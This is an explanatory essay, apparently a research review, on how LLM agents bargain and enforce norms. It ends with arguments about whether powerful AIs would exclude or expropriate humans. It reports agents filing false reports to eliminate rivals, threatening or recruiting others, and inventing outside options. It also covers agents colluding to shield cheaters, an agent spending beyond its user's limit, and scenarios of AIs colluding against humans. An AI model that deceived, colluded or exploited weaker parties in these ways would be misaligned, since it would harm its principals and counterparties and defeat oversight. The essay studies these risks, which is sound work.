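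More capable models mainly created more value. The top models captured 98.9% of the available surplus, compared with 91.0% for the most basic ones, although they took slightly longer to agree. The split between buyer and seller depended more on the provider than on capability. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's Gemini and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

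These tendencies carried over when the top models from different providers bargained with each other. Gemini got 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Qwen is highly capable but kept only 27% as a seller, the worst result of the three, so general ability would have been a poor guide for a firm choosing a model to sell for it.

Among models from the same provider, the stronger one still did better. Against a seller using GPT-5.2, a buyer using the same model got 37.9% of the surplus, and a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Swapping which side had the stronger model shifted the split by roughly 17 points, about as much as the largest shift from swapping which provider's model was the seller. Liang and Xu conclude that the advantage seen in Project Deal doesn't hold reliably across providers.

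That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on only three providers, and "provider" is a proxy for whatever training a provider's models share. Models from one provider can also differ a lot, so a new release could easily change the ranking. The buyer's share in Qwen's games against itself ranged from 53% to 91% depending on the model, a wider spread than the 30-point gap between the Qwen and OpenAI averages.

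The two sides' patience influenced the split more than capability or provider did. Each prompt stated this patience as a discount factor for each side, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. A patient agent can hold out for better terms, much as an agent with a good outside option can. Anyone can tell an agent to act as if delay didn't matter, but that may not be enough to help a weaker party in a real market. Both agents in the experiment knew each other's stated patience, whereas a small supplier that needs cash this week would have to make the other side believe that it can wait.

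This also qualifies the finding that instructions hardly matter. Telling an agent to be aggressive affects its manner, but giving it a discount factor changes the problem it is trying to solve. MIT Sloan describes an international competition in which entrants wrote prompts for agents that played more than 180,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite the results as evidence that prompt strategy is one of the main influences on outcomes. Skill at writing prompts could therefore become another source of inequality between the people agents represent.

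### Agents that don't use their advantage

A stronger position helps an agent only if the agent uses it. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models, all now old, negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. If neither side has other options, the Nash solution is $230,000, which was also the median price among human negotiators. The models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500.

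The researchers then gave one side or both a strong or weak outside option, together with low or high time pressure. If a seller had another offer of $231,000, for example, the Nash price would rise to $233,000. The table gives median prices, in thousands of dollars, for cases where only one side's position changed and the agents also had details about the house.

| Position | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
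|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

Two models settled on the same price in every row. With o4-mini, a weak seller got $8,700 more than a strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini gave a strong buyer a clearly better price than a weak buyer, and it gave strong and weak sellers the same price.

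Agents like these would accidentally give some protection to people with poor outside options, because the other side wouldn't exploit its advantage. They would also give a poor price to anyone disadvantaged by a model's fixed habit, such as a seller represented by GPT-4o-mini. Each model in the experiment bargained with a copy of itself, so the results cover unequal bargaining positions but can't show how a stronger model would treat a weaker one. The human prices come from the version without added leverage, so they don't show how far people would have exploited it.

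An agent may also have better information about its partner and fail to use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) simulated car sales in which a buyer and a seller negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each side had its own priorities, and in some conditions one side received a ranked summary of the other's. A seller who knows the buyer badly wants fast delivery should be able to offer it in exchange for a higher price.

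Qwen3-235B played both sides, and the researchers repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1. In their written reasoning, the informed agents often identified their partner's priorities early and correctly. Yet when only the seller had this information, the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off than when neither had it.

Cosentino and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing successive offers. They measured how far each new offer moved toward what the agent believed its partner wanted, and whether it also improved the terms the agent itself valued most. A good negotiator concedes in exchange for gains, but these agents often conceded without getting anything comparable back, and sellers were more accommodating than buyers. Requiring an agent to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient.

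The final terms depended much more on the first price either side proposed than on what the two sides valued. This may help explain the price gap in Project Deal. The Opus agent that sold the ruby for $65 started at $60 and let several buyers bid the price up, while the Haiku agent started at $40 and let a buyer talk it down. Aggressive owners also got higher prices because of higher asking prices. A stronger model might therefore get better deals partly by opening well, which doesn't require any deeper insight into the weaker one. If so, a weaker agent could close some of the gap by looking up a reasonable opening price.

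These two studies don't contradict Project Deal, because neither pits a more capable model against a less capable one. They do suggest that a large advantage in bargaining power or information won't automatically lead to a much better price. The agents also couldn't practise against a particular partner, as an extorter does while it learns. Newer models may use their leverage better, and weak parties would then lose whatever protection the other side's incompetence gave them.

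### From a bad price to a harmful deal

Some agents spend more than their users want to. Stanford HAI describes a case in which a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally sells for $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900. If $500 was a firm limit, the buyer would have been better off with no deal.

Liang and Xu measured such failures systematically. The most basic models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the top ones. Capability therefore matters far more for avoiding losses than for getting a good share. These results are the clearest evidence in these studies that weaker models can leave their owners worse off than not trading at all.

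The two harms have different remedies. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent accepts it. This restores the agent's ability to refuse a losing deal without relying on a stronger partner's goodwill. The check is simple arithmetic when the owner knows the costs or has set a firm limit. But it would not help a Haiku user who sold a $65 ruby for $35 if $35 was above their minimum.

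A weaker agent may sign a loss-making contract because it miscalculated, not because the other agent broke a norm. To learn whether strong agents show less restraint toward weak ones, researchers would need to examine the strong agents' behavior as well as the weak agents' outcomes. Shah and colleagues report that o4-mini invented an outside option in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people. The model was bargaining with a copy of itself, so the result doesn't show whether it would lie more often to a partner less able to catch it.

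Researchers could test this directly by pairing the same strong model with partners of different ability and counting its false claims. They could also have the partner make an obvious mistake, such as leaving a zero off a price, and see whether the strong model points it out. If it corrects capable partners but takes advantage of weak ones, its restraint is selective. If it treats both alike, the weak partner's lower payoff comes from a difference in bargaining skill alone.

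Developers are starting to consider what restraint an agent owes the other side. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. Lawyers are a useful model because they may bargain hard over price but must not lie about material facts. Agents need a similar line between hard bargaining and lying, because an agent that is too considerate can fail its own client, as the accommodating sellers did, and agents that favour each other could leave both clients worse off.

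## Which forms of enforcement can hold strong agents to a norm?

A rule against lying in negotiations protects a weaker agent only if those who break it are penalized. The strongest agents are the hardest to hold to such a rule because they can absorb most penalties or retaliate. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that gains 2 by taking from a weak partner stops only if taking will lower its later payoffs by at least 2.2 a round, and the weak partner can't impose that loss alone. The rest of the penalty has to come from other agents, a platform or a binding agreement.

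### Punishment by peers

In peer punishment, an agent gives up something of its own to lower an offender's payoff. A bystander needs a reason to do this for another agent's sake, and it has to punish the right agent. Language models have had trouble with both.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, put 12 copies of a model in a game where one agent gives away some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. In a second version, the donor could also punish the recipient by spending some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. This option raised the final resources of groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and sharply lowered those of Gemini 1.5 Flash groups. The Gemini agents punished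 in about one encounter in seven. The Claude agents punished in fewer than one in a thousand, so if punishment helped them, it probably worked mostly as a threat. The Claude groups' results varied so much over five runs that chance may explain some of the gain.

An agent may also be punished for punishing. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) gave seven GPT-4 agents a test worth about 50 points, on which they could gain about 30 more by cheating. All the agents then learned who had cheated and discussed it. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another, so cheating raised an agent's expected score only if the chance of punishment was below one in three.

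Horiguchi and colleagues told each agent how bold and how vengeful to be, and ran the bold and vengeful group ten times. In two runs nearly every agent cheated, and the others punished agents that punished cheating, because they saw this as disrupting order. In two other runs, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. The agents' stated reasons included protecting those who used the same strategy. The researchers describe this as a metanorm, a norm about enforcement. The best-known metanorm is to punish those who fail to punish, which would give bystanders a reason to defend a victim. But the metanorm in these runs protected cheaters from enforcement.

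Newer studies also report misdirected punishment. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four agents contributed to a shared fund and could then sanction each other. At some model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The direction of this pattern depended on model size, and the results varied substantially with prompt wording. Designers therefore can't assume that punishment will fall on free-riders, though the study doesn't show that models generally punish generosity.

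*Outraged AI* (2025) compared how people and four models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, punished unfair splits of 30 units. The models punished more often than people and were generally less sensitive to the cost of punishing. People punished more as the split became more unequal, whereas the models' punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14 and then stayed high. Agents like these might defend a victim when a self-interested bystander would not, but they would also punish trivial breaches.

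Even well-aimed punishment may not work against the strongest agent. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, an agent with 10 units can destroy only 20 of a partner's 1,000 by spending everything it has, while the partner can destroy all 10 by spending 5. Giving every agent the right to punish can therefore strengthen the agents that need protection least. The evolutionary biologist Gavrilets notes in lecture slides that, among animals, it is the bullies that punish others.

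### Handing enforcement to an authority

When language models write their own rules, they seem to leave enforcement to an outside party. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always ones that the simulation or an overseer would impose. They never proposed a rule for peer punishment, in which an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. An evolutionary search for good rules did produce peer punishment.

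A shared rule can help even when enforcement is informal. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated ten villagers who fish from a lake. Each round, the agents chose how hard to fish, could punish one another, saw how others were doing, and proposed and voted on a policy. The simulation ended after 50 rounds, or earlier if the fish stock collapsed or any villager starved.

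The researchers tested voting and learning from others separately with three of the models. Groups that could only vote lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could only learn from successful neighbours and 16.2 for groups that could do neither. Groups that began with selfish instructions, such as "Compete to harvest more than others", lasted 38.2 rounds when they could only vote. Seeing who had earned the most may have encouraged selfish agents to copy short-term winners.

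It's unclear how much of this depended on punishment. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through a run, cooperation collapsed faster, but their agents followed simple programmed rules and weren't language models. In their published settings, agents also lost nothing by punishing, which removes a bystander's main reason not to punish.

One group of DeepSeek-R1 agents came close to an inclusive norm. By round 40, an agent had proposed that everyone contribute part of their earnings to a common pool according to ability. By round 50, the proposal called for larger contributions from those able to make them and priority for two named villagers who needed help to survive. But the simulation had no action for giving fish to someone else, so the group could not carry this out.

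### When agents abuse the reporting system

An authority that can remove an agent doesn't have to worry about retaliation as a peer does. It still has to find out what happened, and it may rely on reports from agents with reasons to lie. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied this problem in three simulated settings. Marketing agents competed for votes from simulated social media users, chatbot services competed for users' preferences, and fishing agents shared a lake. Every agent received a list of norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report others for breaking them. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

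Half the agents in each group were misaligned. Some used a model fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. Others received prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to use reports as a weapon.

At first, any report against an agent led to its immediate removal. The fine-tuned agents broke norms and filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Some reasoned explicitly about eliminating rivals. A few threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to file reports. In the marketing and chatbot settings, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as misaligned ones.

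The same fine-tuned agents mostly filed accurate reports when they were fishing. A marketing agent gains from removing any competitor, honest or not, whereas a fishing agent gains most from removing those that take too many fish. Self-interest therefore led agents to report honestly when the breach also harmed them. It wouldn't protect a weak victim whose mistreatment harms nobody else. It also didn't restrain the agents told to win at all costs, whose false reports removed most agents from the lake within three rounds.

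Ye and Steinhardt then compared four sturdier designs:

- In Checked, a small language model examines each report before anyone is removed.
- Backfire adds removal of the reporter if the check fails.
- RepVote gives each agent a reliability score based on its past reports. A report adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion score, and a check takes place only once that total reaches 2/3.
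- EscRepVote works the same way, but false reports count more heavily than valid ones, and each further false report carries a larger penalty weight than the last.

Suppose v of an agent's reports have proved valid and f have proved false. Its reliability under RepVote is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

Under EscRepVote it is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where k sets how heavily false reports count. Every agent starts at 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough for a check. After three valid and three false reports, an agent has a reliability of 0.56 under RepVote, and two more of its reports trigger a check. With k = 3, its reliability under EscRepVote is 0.21, and a check takes four. An agent that keeps mixing true and false reports in equal numbers settles near 0.5 under RepVote, but its score keeps falling under EscRepVote.

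The table shows how well each design removed violators without removing compliant agents. A score of 1 means the design did no better than removing agents at random. The first three columns cover fine-tuned agents, and the last gives the worst result across all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent.

| Design | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
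| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did better, scoring up to 6.83, when prompts explicitly told agents to abuse the system, because it removed the abusers quickly. But it also removed honest agents that made a mistake or that the small checking model misjudged. EscRepVote gives less weight to an agent's later reports after a false one, but never removes the agent for it.

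That is still a problem for a weaker agent that is honest but bad at recognising breaches. After three honest mistakes and no valid reports, its reliability with k = 3 is 2/21, and it would have to report an offender seven times to trigger a check. Victims that have trouble telling mistreatment from bad luck are the most likely to have their reports discounted. Other agents could report on their behalf if they had a reason to.

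Ye and Steinhardt's agents differed in behavior, not in strength. Removal should in principle work as well on a strong agent as on a weak one, since neither earns anything afterwards, but a platform may hesitate to remove the agent that brings in the most business. The checker is also a weak point, because it had only about 0.6 billion parameters while the agents it judged had 80 billion. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated adversary could target the checker directly, which their experiments didn't include.

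### Reputation without an authority

Agents can also enforce a norm by refusing to cooperate with anyone known to have broken it. This requires no authority, and the agent that refuses often keeps resources it would have spent on cooperating. Refusal can discipline a strong agent that still needs partners, if those partners learn what it did, but not one that can take what it wants without anyone's cooperation.

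Other agents must also be able to tell a justified refusal from an ordinary breach, or they will shun the agents that enforce the norm. In Vallinder and Hughes's game, donors saw what the recipient had last given, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. Cooperation among the Claude agents increased less when donors saw only one step.

Most studies of reputation among learning agents give the agents a rule for judging others, but in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents learn the rule from their rewards. Each of ten agents kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shared its scores with its neighbours in a network. Each agent learned how to combine its neighbours' scores with its own experience, and how to act on the result.

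In one test, Song and colleagues placed a single learner among nine agents with fixed strategies, two of which always cooperated. The learner cooperated slightly less with those two than with the others, since they never retaliated. According to them, it didn't exploit the two fully because word would have spread to agents that did respond to reputation. Gossip thus gave some protection to agents that didn't defend themselves.

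When all ten agents were learners, the rules they learned depended on their place in the network. In a fully connected network, they all learned the same rule. They tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and to cooperate with partners they had defected against. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs developed a similar pattern. Agents with few connections always cooperated with a partner unless both had cooperated the last time, in which case they cooperated only some of the time.

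Song and colleagues suggest that hubs hear gossip from many sources, while agents at the edge depend on local information and become more cautious and generally more cooperative. If so, poorly connected agents may give more than they get back, but this is a guess because the charts of these rules don't show what agents earn. A hub's opinions also reach more of the group. In another test, a cooperative learner at the hub spread cooperation through a population that would otherwise have defected. A powerful agent in the same position might be able to damage a weaker agent's reputation just as widely, but the experiment didn't test this.

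### Binding contracts and mediators

A contract changes the payoff of each action before anyone acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents might get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If they sign a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 2 to its partner, defecting against a cooperator yields 1 and cooperating with a defector yields 2. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

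A mediator can get the same result without payments. Each agent may let the mediator choose its move. The mediator announces in advance that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent gets 2 by delegating and at most 1 by choosing its own move. If the other agent doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting, so in either case delegating is never worse than defecting.

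Tewolde and colleagues also tested these arrangements in *CoopEval*, the benchmark in which recent models defected throughout single-round dilemmas. Six models played four dilemmas with every combination of partners. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed a design, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning design. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the averages after models that earned more had gradually replaced those that earned less.

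| Arrangement | Six models in equal numbers | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation did badly, and more detailed records made it worse. Vallinder and Hughes found the opposite with Claude. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators make the right choice easier to see, whereas reputation requires an agent to interpret a history. The agents in *CoopEval* also had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. The low scores may therefore reflect the two versions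 of reputation tested rather than reputation in general.

Models' scores with contracts varied widely around the average. Gemini 3 Flash scored 1.14 without reasoning and 1.06 with it, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, which was possible only because others got less. GPT-4o, the oldest model, scored 0.45. With a mediator it scored only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. Models could also score low for reasons other than weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

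The near-perfect scores after selection are also less reassuring because selection raised the average partly by replacing the models that did worst. In one public goods game with contracts, it almost eliminated GPT-4o and two other models. A population can therefore become fully cooperative after its weaker members have gone. Tewolde writes that researchers are studying whether these arrangements let stronger agents exploit weaker ones.

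Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of arrangement can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game, although repeated play and reputation also require that the game be likely enough to continue. Equal players in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium, but a strong agent may already do better without the norm. Suppose A gets 4 a round by taking from B and 3 by not taking, while B gets 0.2 if A takes and 3 if A doesn't. A has no reason to sign a contract that only forbids taking.

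A would sign if B paid it enough. Any payment between 1 and 2.8 per round leaves both better off, and the Nash bargaining solution is 1.9, which gives A 4.9 and B 1.1. The contract protects B from a worse outcome, but only because B pays A every round not to harm it.

A contract also needs an enforcer that A can't defy. In *CoopEval*, the software adjusts the payoffs automatically, so an agent can't refuse to pay. Between firms, the enforcer would have to be a court or a platform that holds the money. Once A has signed, such an enforcer can hold A to the contract however strong A is, so a contract helps B most if A signs before learning that it will be the stronger side.

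### Coalitions against a bully

Even if no authority is stronger than A, several weaker agents together might be. Suppose each can lower A's payoff by 0.5 a round. A must expect to lose at least 2.2 to be deterred, so it takes five of them. Each has reason to hold back unless it expects four others to join, especially if A can single out the first to act.

In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), Gavrilets suggests why a bystander would join a victim against a bully. In a group whose members compete, a bully that takes a victim's resources also gets ahead of everyone else. Suppose a bully has 3 units of food, a bystander 2 and a victim 1, and each one's expected share of the next generation is proportional to the square of its food. The bystander's share is 4 out of 14, or 29%. If the bully takes the victim's unit, the squares become 16, 4 and 0, and the bystander's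 share falls to 20%, even though it still has 2 units.

The bystander therefore gains by stopping the theft, even if it feels no sympathy and expects no favour in return. The numbers are only an illustration, and the effect depends on extra food being worth more to those who already have a lot. If shares were proportional to food, the bystander would have a third either way. Gavrilets shows that an inherited tendency to side with victims can evolve under this pressure, which greatly reduces inequality within the group. This can happen only if coalitions are highly effective against bullies.

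This logic applies to AI agents that compete for a limited prize, such as the marketing agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, where a rival that grows by cheating takes votes from everyone else. An agent whose payoff doesn't depend on how well others do has no such reason to intervene.

Coalitions also have to form, and communication may help. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (Calmettes and Weiss, 2017) models individuals who want to dominate and resent being dominated. As language develops in the model, gossip lets resentful individuals organise against whoever dominates them, until a coalition of the whole population suddenly becomes dominant. However, the model assumes this resentment, and a learning agent would need some other motive, such as the one Gavrilets describes.

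### Why the strong may refuse to expel the weak

A coalition that can defeat a bully can also turn on its own weakest member. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) examines when it will. In the paper's model, each individual has some amount of power, nobody can make binding promises, and a ruling coalition decides who gets what. The coalition lasts only if it can defeat any challenger and no group within it can break away and become a lasting ruling coalition itself.

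Suppose three agents have powers of 30, 40 and 50, and any group with more than half the power of those still present can expel the rest. The agents with 40 and 50 could expel the one with 30, but the agent with 50 would then hold more than half of the remaining 90 and could expel the agent with 40. The agent with 40 can foresee this, so it refuses to help expel the weakest agent, which is therefore safe.

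This protection depends on how power is distributed. The table assumes that each agent wants to stay in the ruling coalition and hold the largest possible share of the coalition's power.

| Powers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | All three stay |
| 5, 30, 40, 50 | The other three expel the agent with 5 |
| 30, 40, 50, 100 | The other three expel the agent with 100 |
| 30, 40, 80 | The agent with 80 expels both others |

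In the second row, the three larger agents can safely expel the smallest because they already form a stable group and it has too little power to affect anyone else's safety. In the third row, the other three agents can expel the strongest because they hold 120 of the 220 units and are stable among themselves. If the agent with 100 units formed a group with only one or two of the others, it could expel them. An earlier version of the paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), also gives conditions under which the most powerful individuals are left out. In the last row, one agent has more than half of the power, so the others cannot restrain it.

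If all agents have nearly equal power, a group of two is unstable because the slightly stronger one can expel the other. A group of three is stable because any two that expelled the third would then be an unstable pair. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because three of their members can take over and form a stable group. In a group of seven, no three have enough power to take over, and any four, five or six that did would then break up, so all seven stay. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the next stable size is 15 and that the pattern continues. A weak member's safety can therefore depend on something as arbitrary as the size of the group. If a stable group of three admits a fourth agent of nearly equal power, for example, it will end up expelling someone.

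Binding contracts would remove this protection. If the agents with 40 and 50 could commit never to expel each other, they could safely expel the agent with 30 and divide its share. The type of contract that produced the most cooperation in *CoopEval* would then help the strong agents exclude the weak one. The weak agent would be protected only if it were a party to the contract or if an authority refused to enforce agreements that harm it.

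## Would AI agents that cooperate with each other leave humans out?

Binding agreements can make it safe for strong agents to expel a weak one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect humans to become the weak agents. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. A page in its online supplement, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, considers the hope that such AIs would need property law among themselves and that the same law would protect humans.

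The supplement gives reasons to doubt that a society of AIs would exist. One AI might dominate the others, or several might merge or build a joint successor. The discussion below assumes that such a society does exist.

### The exclusion argument

Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiate a trade. According to the supplement, this agreement wouldn't require them to treat most of the Earth as human property if humans couldn't put up much resistance. Worry about being seen as a thief by other AIs might not stop an AI from stealing from humans, just as someone who watches a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer robs people.

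The supplement also cites history, noting that human law protects animals only where that suits human values and tastes, and that until fairly recently people often ignored the property of other cultures. These examples can also support a more hopeful view, since some of the groups that gained protection had little power to demand it. But where they gained protection because people came to care about them, their example offers no reassurance if AIs are indifferent to humans, as the argument assumes.

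In the earlier example with two strong agents and a weak one, both strong agents would have gained from a selective norm, but neither could establish it alone. The supplement suggests that two AIs might establish one together by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, redesigning themselves so that others can read them, or supervising the construction of a third AI that both trust. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

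The supplement compares human ownership of an AI-run world to a city where mice own most of the property and the human residents must obey them. It would be surprising if that arrangement lasted, though nobody could say exactly how it would end. Unlike the mice, people have an advantage that the comparison leaves out, because they build AIs, shape their values and can still switch them off, though this matters only if people use that advantage while they have it.

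### Trust between agents that can read each other

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another page of the supplement, describes a form of trust that humans couldn't take part in. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied programs that read each other's code before playing one round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

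Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each waits for proof that the other will. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot can find the proof and will cooperate, so P is true. The system can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. This works even if they are written in different programming languages.

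A related program, PrudentBot, cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but defects against certain "suckers", such as a program that always cooperates. It follows this selective norm even though no program can retaliate later in a single-round game. A program can avoid PrudentBot's defection by making its own cooperation depend on what PrudentBot will do, but humans can't do this if they can't inspect how an AI makes decisions.

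The supplement compares humans to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 to them if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell working cars from broken ones should buy only if at least 80% of the cars on offer work. But if the seller can recognise such buyers and shows them only broken cars, those buyers should never buy. People can easily be in this position without realising it, much as participants in Project Deal didn't seem to notice that a weaker agent had got them worse deals.

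The supplement describes a deal in which humans let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and it promises them a share of the future in return. Even a sincere promise might not bind the mature system, just as few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. To rely on the promise, humans would have to predict how the mature system would decide. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that this is impossible in principle, only that humans are far from being able to do it, and that an AI could tamper with any tools it offered to help them.

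AIs may also find each other harder to read than the argument implies. FairBot is a short program, while current AI systems are enormous neural networks, and according to the supplement, real AIs are unlikely to rely on proofs. If AIs, like humans, can't verify each other's intentions, they lose much of their advantage over humans in making deals, though they could still coordinate in the ways people do.

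### Could shared law protect humans?

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more that future robots obey the law than that they share human values. He compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the residents to respect their property. If robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans, they have a reason not to undermine it.

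This protection comes from AIs' fear of what seizing human property would do to their own, so it doesn't require humans to be able to punish anyone. Suppose total wealth is 100, of which humans own 1 and AIs own 99. If the AIs seize the human share, they will have 100, but there is a chance q that they will stop trusting each other's property claims and lose half of everything in the resulting conflict. On average they will have 100 − 50q, so seizure leaves them worse off if q is above 2%. If humans own 50, however, the AIs also start with 50, and seizure leaves them better off on average at any q below 100%.

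Shared law therefore protects a small human share much better than a large one. Hanson's retirees have modest savings in a rich country, whereas humans today own almost everything. The protection would be strongest if AIs had legally acquired most of the world's wealth before humans lost the power to punish them. Even then, AIs could lower q by drawing a clear line between human property and their own, and being able to read each other's intentions would help them do so. The line would be harder to draw if humans and AIs owned shares in the same firms.

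Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argues that AIs with varied goals would usually gain more from trade and compromise than from violence, because war is destructive and its outcome is uncertain. This is a good reason for peace between sides that can hurt each other, but once humans can't fight back, attacking them may do AIs little harm and have a predictable outcome. The main restraint on AIs is then the risk of conflict with each other, so Barnett's reply depends on the same doubt as Hanson's.

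The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Without these rights, they argue, humans and an AI with different goals face a prisoner's dilemma. Humans may shut down the AI at any time, so it has a reason to attack them first, which gives humans more reason to shut it down. If the two sides can trade, each would lose future gains by attacking.

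This proposal would also let AIs build up property of their own, which strengthens Hanson's argument. But courts can protect human property from an AI only if someone can make the AI obey their rulings. If nobody can, an AI that keeps its contracts does so because future trade is worth more to it than what it could take now.

### When would a powerful AI leave humans something?

The economist Henry Thompson studies that comparison in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). In his model, a superintelligent AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. Thompson first assumes that humans can punish theft, then removes their defences one at a time.

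**Credible sanctions.** To deter an AI from stealing, humans must be able to punish it and must prefer punishing it to accepting the loss. Suppose an AI can buy zinc from humans or steal it. If a theft would do 10 units of harm, and recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would take 4, humans would punish the theft, so the AI buys the zinc. If the response would take 12, humans would let the theft go, so the AI steals. Even if the response would take only 4, humans would ignore a theft that did 3 units of harm, so an AI could take a lot through small thefts unless humans committed themselves to punishing every one.

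**Flight to a rival.** Now the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control nearby areas. If it steals everything, it gets S in that round, but humans then move much of their production to a rival's area and the AI gets s in each later round. It can instead take a smaller amount, T, in every round, which is too little to make humans leave.

With a discount factor of δ, taking the smaller amount forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taking less is at least as good if

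T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra amount the AI gets by stealing everything now. The left side is the drop in its later income, discounted by one round. If S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, the condition is 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI holds back if δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, taking 6 a round is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28. At δ = 0.2, the values are 7.5 and 10.5, so the AI steals.

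This is the earlier condition δh ≥ 2 with different numbers. Humans don't harm the AI here, but it loses 8 a round because their production has gone elsewhere.

Humans also need somewhere better to go. In Thompson's model, the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the AIs agreed to take the same amount everywhere, or to turn away anyone who fled, humans would lose this protection. Thompson lists collusion among AIs as one way humans could become trapped. Better cooperation between AIs could therefore make things worse for humans even if no AI became stronger.

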